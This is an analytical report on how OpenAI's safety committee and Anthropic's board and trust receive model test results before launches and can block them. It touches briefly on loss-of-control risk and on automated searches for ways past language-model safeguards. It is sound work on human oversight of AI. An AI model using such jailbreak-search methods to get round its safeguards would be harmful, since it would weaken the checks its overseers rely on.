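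In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It uses numbered tiers, and its third tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The SAG's recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a model's risks. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

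Not For Private Gain called the new document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the new document largely covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. This difference matters more because OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks the newer, narrower framework. OpenAI responds that the two documents work together and that the older one goes beyond what the law requires.

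OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of models at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still relying on the April 2025 version when it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on September 1, 2026. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its safeguards.

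OpenAI publicly described many of Astra's safeguards and may have specified its standards internally, but the SSC had no published Critical standard to check the safeguards against. Most of the framework OpenAI is now rewriting dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI said the SSC would approve an integrated safety framework with clear criteria for launches. If that promise covers the rewrite, the committee has a chance to add a rule that the reports be delivered automatically and by a deadline.

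### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first launch that the company treated, as a precaution, as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, which it might do by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in practice automatically.

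In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This caution is sensible, but it makes a High rating harder for an overseer to interpret. A precautionary High could mean that the model came close to the threshold, or that the tests had become too easy to show whether it had crossed. A committee member would need the Capabilities Report to know which.

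Under the Preparedness Framework, the High label requires OpenAI to have strong security controls. OpenAI must also have strong safeguards against misuse before outside release, and strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The framework's list of safeguards attaches no condition to the misalignment requirement, but its description of the risk refers to cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. If OpenAI thought a model lacked this autonomy, it could argue that the misalignment safeguards were unnecessary.

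Not For Private Gain noted that some critics claimed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's AI safety law, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever was right, a board committee should hear before the launch about a dispute over what the company's own rules require. The framework leaves the assessment of safeguards to the SAG and the decision to leadership.

A system card for such a launch can meet the framework's requirements without mentioning the committee. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying the model, along with information about the safeguards if the model is above the High threshold. These disclosures correspond to the first three rows of the table above and part of the fourth. OpenAI does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, or to say when the SSC heard about the results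 and how it responded.

The High designation shows how OpenAI resolved the threshold question, but not whether the SSC received the evidence before the launch, agreed with the precaution or asked for anything more. Seven months later, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had used its powers over releases.

### Changes in 2026

The committee's known membership changed once in 2026, when Christiano joined in September. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, making him the second committee member who can follow that board's discussions without sharing its responsibilities. The Foundation's announcement confirms Kolter as chair but doesn't name the other members. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still directors of the Foundation that month.

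Christiano's appointment also matters for the 2025 agreements, which gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who was not on the PBC's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, did not count because they joined both boards. Christiano appears to satisfy Delaware's version of the term. But California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", which on a strict reading could mean someone already on the non-profit's board in October 2025.

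The Foundation announced no change to the committee's remit. It said the SSC governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the PBC, which matches the 2025 terms. The remit could still have changed privately, because the memorandum requires OpenAI to notify California's attorney general but not the public.

OpenAI was reportedly planning a share offering for 2027 or sooner, which would put these arrangements under more pressure. Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's control and the SSC's contractual rights would survive the offering. A prospectus would be an obvious place to confirm this. The Foundation already has some protection, because the PBC generally needs its written approval to create new shares with a vote on directors, and California must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a material reduction in its own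 special share rights. The SSC's contract has less protection. OpenAI must send any material amendment to the attorney general "promptly", which could be after the amendment takes effect. A material change to the committee's authority would still require advance notice.

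## What can Anthropic's board and trust see, and what can they stop?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) does not include a power to halt a particular release, like the one OpenAI gave its committee. Anthropic's board can still stop a launch, because the chief executive answers to the directors, who can tell him to wait or replace him. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no such authority over him. If a test result alarms the trustees, they can try to persuade the directors or can replace some of them. They can block a decision themselves only when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on what its competitors are doing.

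The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The committee looks like the counterpart of OpenAI's SSC, but the RSP gives it no task. The duties in the RSP are owed to the whole board and the Trust. Managers may well share information with the committee anyway, but the RSP doesn't require them to.

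### Who elects the directors?

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, the company describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose | Yes |
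| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on the same general matters as Class A | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |

The Trust's majority is four of the board's seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held the seven seats on October 7, before the offering. Common stockholders elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors holding preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust elected Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and its fourth seat was vacant. The chief executive could break ties on the board.

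Because of the vacancy, the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, so a vote to delay a model could have tied. Dario Amodei would then have had the deciding vote on whether to overrule his own decision. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, which would have given the directors they chose a majority.

The offering gave the founders control of the three seats that the Trust doesn't fill, because 50.1% of the vote is enough to win any election among the other stockholders. Financial Express, citing the revised prospectus, reported that each continuing founder has one vote within Founder LLC. If a simple majority decides how Founder LLC votes, four founders can choose all three directors. thezvi calls one of the Trust's four seats "trickier" than the others. Any condition on that seat could decide whether the Trust's directors have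 a majority on the seven-member board.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake in a launch. The revised prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, as of September 30. At $111.50, the price at which trading opened in November, each holding was worth about $27 billion. This explains why Anthropic wanted people with no shares to choose most of the board, though it doesn't show that the founders would release a dangerous model. Selling shares would not weaken the founders' control, because their special vote doesn't depend on their economic stake. The prospectus warns that the interests of the founders and the Trust may both differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

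The Trust's power to elect a majority of the board also works against independence, because it leads Nasdaq to treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some rules, including the one that requires an independent nominating and governance committee. The Standard reported that Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on that committee, which at most companies proposes new directors. The trustees can still elect whomever they like.

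### How could others overrule the Trust?

Anthropic set up the Trust so that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can amend its terms without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust, called this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions. The required majority grows over time, as the company gains experience with the Trust and its technology becomes more powerful. The designers described the whole arrangement as a modest experiment, and investors could reasonably ask for some protection in case the trustees behaved badly.

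Before the offering, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let stockholders convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several share classes consented. Defenders of the Trust have sometimes argued that nobody can take away its seats without its agreement, which is true of the certificate but not of the trust agreement. loops found no provision in the certificate for overriding the trustees and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not made public. The 2023 account by the Trust's designers supports that conclusion.

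As thezvi reads the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which makes the employees' Class E stock more important than its vote on "limited matters" might suggest. An employee's Class E vote depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, thezvi explains, so employees who have given up a large part of their own gains would have the most say. These employees would personally have less to lose from a delayed launch than other shareholders. But they might still want their charities to receive as much as possible, and they work for the executives whose decision the trustees would be questioning.

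According to The Standard, the founders' special vote and Class E will end once most of the founders have gone, and the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. If those terms cover the Trust's directors, the trustees will have to wait years to replace all of them by ordinary election, or use their power to remove them. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock passing to someone with no commitment to its mission, in which case directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

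### Is the Trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the Trust has real power. One commenter took the author's worry to be that the Trust might be "ineffective by design", and thought it would be more worrying if a body that looked effective by design proved ineffective in practice. Other critics have objected that Anthropic did not disclose how large a majority of stockholders could override the trustees. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether an override would need nearly every investor or only a few of the largest.

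In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to give its directors the right incentives at "key junctures", when the company's decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. On this view, the Trust doesn't need a veto over models, because directors chosen by trustees who own no shares will be freer to put safety first, and will know this before any dispute begins. Stockholders can't simply vote in friendlier trustees, because the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

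The Trust can choose four of seven directors, a power no outside investor has, so "powerless" seems too strong. But the critics are right that this power is conditional, since others can override the trustees and the public could not read the terms until the offering. The empty seat was a weakness in practice that the trustees could correct themselves. Even thezvi, who expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Questioning a test of a model's biological weapons skills is a different task from electing sensible directors for a large company, and it requires the trustees and directors to receive the results.

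### Before 2026: reports before the launch

The RSP has governed this flow of results since September 2023. Anthropic introduced its capability and safeguards reports in version 2.0, in October 2024. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 revised the thresholds and security rules but made no changes to the reporting chain. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, a finding moved through the company in five steps:

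1. Staff checked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed. It met this test if it had improved as much as a fourfold increase in effective computing power would allow, or if six months of improvements had accumulated since then. If neither applied, no further testing was necessary, though management could still order it.
2. For a model that met the test, staff ran a full assessment on a version without the usual safety training, using the kind of tools a realistic attacker would have.
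3. They wrote a Capability Report, which presented the results, argued that the model was far enough below the thresholds, and made recommendations about deployment.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision.
5. If they decided to deploy the model, they had to share their decision, the report and any internal or outside feedback with the board and the Trust "before moving forward".

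Anthropic had to apply its ASL-3 protections unless staff could show that a model was safely below the threshold of significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. This applied even without proof that the model could give such help. Anthropic designed the protections to resist persistent misuse and theft by most attackers outside governments. Staff set out the case for them in a Safeguards Report, which went to the same two executives and then to the board and the Trust.

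This chain had two advantages over OpenAI's. The board and the Trust were entitled to the full reports, not just a briefing, and to other staff's criticism of them. They also had to receive everything before the launch. The full reports could reveal weaknesses in the evaluations. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic (2026), the company's log of RSP updates, records that the internal Capability Report disclosed this. A director who read that report could see that the scores might be too low.

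But the policy did not require either body to approve anything, and it set no minimum time between sending the reports and releasing the model. The rule also did not cover models that had not improved enough to need a full assessment. If the company could not put the ASL-3 protections in place in time, the chief executive and RSO could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. They had to share that plan with the board and the Trust, but not necessarily before acting on it.

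### Risk Reports since February 2026

Anthropic's February rewrite of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), replaced the reports on individual models with a Risk Report on all its publicly released models, plus internal models that could pose significant additional risks. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, regardless of when it launches models. The report describes how each kind of catastrophe might happen, the test results, the protections and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

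Company experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. Then it goes to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" about the risk assessment and any resulting plans for development or deployment. After approving the report, they must "promptly" share their decisions, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Trust.

The change in timing matters most for a body that wants to influence a launch. Version 2.2 required management to send the evidence before going ahead. Since version 3.0, management has had to send it only after the two executives have approved a Risk Report, and a model can be released to the public between reports.

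Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) can lengthen the wait because a Risk Report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic set that date at March 1, released a model on March 2 and published the report on March 31, the report would not have to cover the new model. The next report might not come out until the end of September, almost seven months after the launch.

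Anthropic partly fills this gap with separate analyses. When it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, for example in the system card. If it concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automating research, it has 30 days to do the same. The policy doesn't require management to send either analysis to the board or the Trust before launch, so directors and trustees may not see a system card until it is published.

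The new reports give an overseer some things that the old ones didn't. A Capability Report covered one model and was mainly an argument about a threshold. A Risk Report has to cover the company's overall risk, any noteworthy cases in which its protections changed or fell short of what it had described, and any safety goals it missed. It must also reassess whether decisions to use risky models internally between reports still appear reasonable, given what the company has since learned. A board that reads two or three consecutive reports can see whether management's judgement has been good. That is useful to a body that supervises managers over several years, but is little help to one that has to decide about a model next week.

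The standard that directors must apply has also changed. Under version 2.2, they could ask whether Anthropic had met a specified set of requirements, such as ASL-3. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid, so for future levels of danger it now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. Directors can no longer assume that crossing a threshold will automatically stop a launch until a particular set of protections is ready.

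### When the board and the Trust must approve

The exception is when an argument about marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's model adds given what competitors already do, "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The chief executive and RSO then can't approve the Risk Report by themselves. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it, so either can block the decision.

A simple example with invented numbers shows when this applies. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack depends on which AI models attackers can use:

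| Models available to attackers | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Only Anthropic's | 0.9% |
| Only a competitor's | 1.0% |
| Both | 1.1% |

Taken alone, Anthropic's model raises the chance from 0.2% to 0.9%, or by 0.7 percentage points. But if the competitor's model is already on sale, adding Anthropic's raises it only from 1.0% to 1.1%, a marginal risk of 0.1 points.

Management could defend the release in three ways. First, it might argue that the model's benefits, perhaps in medicine, justify even the 0.7 points. That argument doesn't depend on the competitor, and the two executives can decide. Second, it might make the same argument but cite the competitor as an additional reason. The two executives still decide, but if Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies even "partly" on marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and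 protections with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Third, management might concede that the benefits don't justify 0.7 points but argue that they justify 0.1. That argument depends on the comparison with the competitor, so the board and the Trust must approve the release.

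The third argument deserves serious consideration. If Anthropic withheld its model, the chance of an attack would fall only from 1.1% to 1.0%, and the world would lose whatever good the model could do. Anthropic adds in the RSP that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

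But the competitor can make the same argument. Once Anthropic's model is on sale, the competitor's raises the chance from 0.9% to 1.1%, only 0.2 points. Each company can call its own contribution small, and the two contributions add up to 0.3 points. Yet together the models raise the chance by 0.9 points, from 0.2% to 1.1%. Neither company counts the remaining 0.6 points, because each treats the other's model as a given. An outside body ought to examine such an argument especially carefully, and the approval rule gives the Trust the chance to do so.

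How often the rule applies depends on who decides that marginal risk plays a "major role". The RSP gives no test for this, but it makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. The RSO, one of the two executives who would lose the final decision, would therefore probably decide whether the rule applied. The executives could also avoid the question by presenting the comparison as only a supporting reason. The trustees would still receive the report soon after approval and could object that management should have asked them first, but the model might already be on sale.

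The Trust's approval is also more independent than the board's. The board includes the chief executive, who has already supported the decision as a manager, and his sister, the president, while the trustees have no role in management. Withholding approval is the closest the Trust can come to vetoing a model.

Since version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a decision that depends on competitors has needed the trustees' consent as well as the board's approval. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had written that it might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. That footnote belonged to the rule on changing the policy, which required the board's approval but only consultation with the Trust.

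However, the board could remove the Trust's consent right by changing the RSP, even if the trustees objected. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees' main protection would be their power over the board, since directors who removed the right could lose their seats.

Anthropic can't use marginal risk as an excuse if it is clearly ahead of its competitors. An appendix to the RSP applies if the company has, or will soon have, a model that meets its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The appendix doesn't give the board or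 the Trust a role in judging whether these conditions are met.

### What version 3.2 gave the Trust

Version 3.2, of April 29, 2026, gave the Trust three new rights. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly, conduct an external review of a Risk Report if they ask for one, and obtain their approval of the reviewers.

The briefings could do most to help the Trust before a launch. They must cover plans and developments related to the Risk Reports, including model training, capability tests, protections and risk analyses. Trustees who hear about a worrying result while a model is still in training have time to ask for the data and talk to the directors they elected. But "regularly" could mean every month or twice a year, and the policy doesn't require a briefing before each release. It also doesn't commit the company to briefing the board on test results. The board may not need that commitment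 because two of the company's top executives sit on it, but the outside directors then depend on what those executives choose to raise.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had to arrange an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable in this sense if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Either the board or the Trust can force this review by declaring that a report leaves out too much, but only if Anthropic has said that the model crossed the threshold. The Trust's new right to request a review doesn't have this condition. It applies to any Risk Report, or to certain sections, and the review may be public or private.

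Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers themselves can't be close to anyone who works there. They shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. Management chooses them after consulting the board, and the Trust can then accept or reject the choice. Before version 3.2, management only had to consult both bodies. The trustees can now block a reviewer they consider too friendly, but they can't appoint one management doesn't want.

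The reviewers see almost everything, because Anthropic can withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information and how good its reasoning is, say where they disagree with it, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings and restricts only the disclosure of confidential information. Their reviews could make up for any lack of technical knowledge among the trustees by giving them an expert opinion that does not come from management.

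The review would probably come too late to affect a launch. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days after that. The policy doesn't suspend a release while they work. The directors and trustees could also have to vote on marginal risk before the reviewers have finished. Anthropic has said that it will try to have reviews completed before the two bodies consider a report and may require this later. For now, the trustees can hold up a decision until they have read the review only if the decision requires their approval.

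Version 3.3, of May 2026, changed one threshold and the rules for analyses of individual models. Version 3.4, of July, did not change the Trust's or the board's powers, but it narrowed staff access to the unredacted Risk Report. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received that report. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is understandable, but part-time directors and trustees depend on staff to point out what a report has missed, and fewer people can now do that.

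Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, whether or not the company has substantiated them, and must hear promptly about any substantiated case that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint is about the RSO, at least one director must be able to receive it. The Trust has no equivalent right to hear about complaints, though its briefings might include them.

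The powers described so far fit the four categories of informed, consulted, must approve and may stop:

| Matter | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 | Versions 3.2 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision to go ahead | Board and Trust informed, before going ahead | Board and Trust informed, after management approves a Risk Report | The same, and the Trust also informed through regular briefings |
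| Decision that depends heavily on marginal risk | Board must approve a change to the policy; Trust consulted | Board and Trust must approve | Board and Trust must approve |
| Choice of external reviewers | No rule | Board and Trust consulted | Board consulted; Trust must approve |
| Changes to the RSP | Board must approve; Trust consulted | Board must approve; Trust consulted | Board must approve; Trust consulted |
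| Halting an ordinary launch | Board may stop it through its general authority; Trust may not | Board may stop it through its general authority; Trust may not | Board may stop it through its general authority; Trust may not |

The Trust gained the most from the 2026 changes, since it can now withhold approval in two cases where it could not before. The board gained much less, but the company no longer has to wait for either of them to see the reports before it goes ahead.

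### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September 2026, after version 3.4 had taken effect. A month later thezvi considered it clearly the best model available from any company. The launch did not in itself require a new Risk Report. It required a separate analysis of the model's risks only if Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 significantly more capable than every model whose risks it had already analysed. Being the most useful product doesn't settle that, because the comparison includes Anthropic's other models and concerns what they could do if misused or misaligned.

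The release date also affects which Risk Report has to cover the new model. A report published as late as the third week of October could describe the company's models as they stood just before the launch and omit Opus 5.5. The next report might then not be due until April 2027.

Outsiders who want to follow the Opus 5.5 findings to the board would start with these two documents. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to record some of the steps in them, but not the ones that involve the board or the Trust:

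| Step | System card | Risk Report that covers the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and analysis of the risks | Required here or in another public document, if the model is significantly more capable | Required |
| Reasons why the benefits justify the risks | Not required | Required |
| The part that competitors' models played in the decision | Not required | Required, if industry-wide risk is high and the decision rests partly on marginal risk |
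| Date on which the board and the Trust received the evidence | Not required | Not required |
| Approval by the board and the Trust, where necessary | Not required | Not required |
| Briefings of the Trust and its requests for review | Not required | Not required |

The third row is the most useful for checking on management. If the Risk Report relies on competitors to justify keeping Opus 5.5 on sale, readers can judge whether marginal risk played a major role and ask Anthropic whether the board and the Trust approved the decision. If the report doesn't mention competitors, management was probably entitled to decide alone.

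Anthropic could easily add to the system card the date on which the trustees and outside directors received the test results. Readers could then see whether they had a day or a month to consider the results before the launch, and the date would reveal nothing about the model's weaknesses or the company's technology. The company must already commission an outside review of its compliance with the RSP's main procedures about once a year, and a reviewer could check the date against the company's records.

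## Can the members judge the results they are shown?

Even a director who receives a full test report a month before a launch has to judge whether its conclusions follow from the results. For GPT-6 Astra, that meant deciding whether successful attacks on one browser and one operating system showed that the model could attack "many" critical systems, and whether refusing 91.5% of forbidden requests was good enough. Few of the people who oversee OpenAI and Anthropic have done technical work on AI. The only member of Anthropic's board who has is the chief executive, whose decisions the board has to check.

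### Who are the members?

The SSC's membership is slightly uncertain. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) listed Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone as members in June 2026, and Paul Christiano joined in September. OpenAI last named Nicole Seligman as a member in 2024. The table includes her because she was probably still a member in November 2025, when O'Brien counted four members in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). For Anthropic, the table shows the directors in office on October 7, 2026, when one of the seven seats was empty, and the four trustees Anthropic named when Ben Bernanke joined the Trust. "Technical work on AI" means researching or building AI models, as described in company announcements and press profiles.

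| Body | Member | Background | Technical work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
| SSC | Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher and US government adviser | Yes |
| SSC | Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None known |
| SSC | Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | None known |
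| SSC | Nicole Seligman (probably) | Former general counsel of Sony | None known |
| Anthropic's board | Dario Amodei | Chief executive, former AI researcher at Google and OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic's board | Daniela Amodei (chair) | President, former head of safety and policy at OpenAI | None known |
| Anthropic's board | Yasmin Razavi | Elected by investors | None known |
| Anthropic's board | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | None known |
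| Anthropic's board | Vas Narasimhan | Physician-scientist, chief executive of Novartis | None known |
| Anthropic's board | Chris Liddell | Former White House official | None known |
| Trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | None known |
| Trust | Richard Fontaine | National security | None known |
| Trust | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | None known |
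| Trust | Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | None known |

By this count, two of the SSC's five members have done technical work on AI, compared with one of Anthropic's six directors and none of the four trustees. Neither member of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee has done such work. Dario Amodei worked on training AI systems with human feedback, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), so he can read a test report. But the outside directors can hardly rely on him to find weaknesses in the case for a launch he has already approved. His sister chairs the board. Hastings is the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The person in that post usually leads the outside directors when an executive chairs the board.

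The count leaves out some relevant knowledge. Nakasone used to lead US Cyber Command, and he may be better placed than a machine-learning professor to judge whether a model that can break into one hardened system could break into many. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, as Anthropic noted when he joined the board. That should help him understand the biology in a report on biological weapons.

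Kolter's research bears directly on whether safeguards work. OpenAI credits him with developing the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot change the model's answer. In 2023 his team showed that a program could automatically search for ways past the safeguards of large language models. Someone with this experience would want to know whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate was measured only against jailbreaks written by hand or also against automated searches like his, which can try far more variations.

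Christiano adds expertise in alignment. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. On joining the committee, he wrote publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, figures he called subjective. He added that the other SSC members were taking the problem seriously.

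Kolter told O'Brien that the SSC's concerns ranged from cyberattacks and biological weapons to the theft of model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves) and chatbots' effects on people's mental health. None of its five members has a known background in biology or mental health, so even this committee depends on other people's expertise in those subjects.

### Outside interests

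When Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up, and "Chief Expert" at the engineering company Bosch. OpenAI disclosed both roles in its announcement but gave no rule on when he would have to step aside from a decision. He may have given up either role since.

Gray Swan's business creates a possible conflict of interest, because AI developers are obvious customers for a company that tests AI security. If OpenAI hired Gray Swan to red-team a model, Kolter would be judging the work of a company he advised, and criticising the launch could upset that company's client. His tie to Gray Swan could also make him stricter, because a company that sells security testing gains when developers take security more seriously.

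A simple rule would have him step aside whenever the committee relies on Gray Swan's results. Before September 2026, that would have left the committee without its only AI researcher on questions where it needed one. Christiano could now fill in for him on those questions.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his CAISI role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents him from testing OpenAI's models for the government while overseeing them for the company. But he can also no longer take part in the government's tests of other developers' models, which would have given him an independent view of how OpenAI's results compare.

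Anthropic pays its trustees only for their time and service. They choose new trustees "in consultation with" the company, so management has some influence over appointments but can't make them.

### How the Trust lost its AI researcher

Christiano was one of the five trustees Anthropic announced in 2023. The others were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, of the development charity Evidence Action; Zachary Robinson, of the charity group Effective Ventures; and Shah, who was already the chair. Anthropic said the group had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano provided the technical expertise in AI safety.

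The trustees also had a similar outlook to the company's leadership. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that at least two trustees, Christiano and Robinson, had connections to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, as did Anthropic's leadership. Trustees who share the founders' worries about AI are likely to take a bad test result seriously, but they may also be slower to doubt the founders' judgement.

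Christiano and Matheny then left, and for a time the Trust had only three members. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Cuéllar had joined. Cuéllar co-led California's working group on frontier models with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and knows AI policy well, but his training is in law and government. Bernanke joined later in the year, and Anthropic said he would contribute in particular to its economic research.

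Shah is the only trustee left from 2023. Financial Express reported that the prospectus calls for five trustees, with AI safety among their fields of expertise. When Bernanke joined, the Trust had four, and Anthropic's summary of their experience listed global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but no longer AI safety.

### What help do they have, and how much time?

Part-time overseers who lack expertise can hire people who have it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy non-profit Encode and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. OpenAI has not announced any staff for the committee or a budget for outside advisers, although its agreement with California entitles the non-profit to borrow people and models from the business. Anthropic's announcements about the Trust don't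 mention staff or advisers either. The trustees' best source of independent expertise is their right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but that review usually comes too late to affect a launch.

Neither company has said whether directors or trustees can try the model versions that testers use, which rarely or never refuse requests, or watch an expert use them. They can use ChatGPT or Claude like any customer, but the public versions reveal little about dangerous abilities because they refuse most harmful requests. A lawyer or an economist would probably learn more from watching a red-teamer for an hour than from reading another page of scores.

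OpenAI has not described a way for employees to tell the SSC privately that they think management has misread a test. At Anthropic, staff complaints reach the board but not necessarily the Trust. Even specialists can find it hard to reach staff. One researcher said in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four groups of outside assessors OpenAI embedded in November 2026 seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

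Most members also have demanding jobs. Kolter heads a university department, D'Angelo runs a technology company and Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drugmakers. Cuéllar planned to take over two Stanford programmes in the summer of 2026 while chairing the board of a large foundation. Neither company has published how many hours the members spend on oversight.

Members have at most the time between the end of testing and the launch to review the final results. Outsiders can rarely work out how long that is, because neither company's policy requires it to publish the date testing ended. OpenAI published the main cybersecurity results for Astra on September 1, 2026, and began the release on September 3, so those tests had finished at least two days before the launch, and possibly weeks before. The SSC could have seen early results long before the public did, or received the final ones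 that same week.

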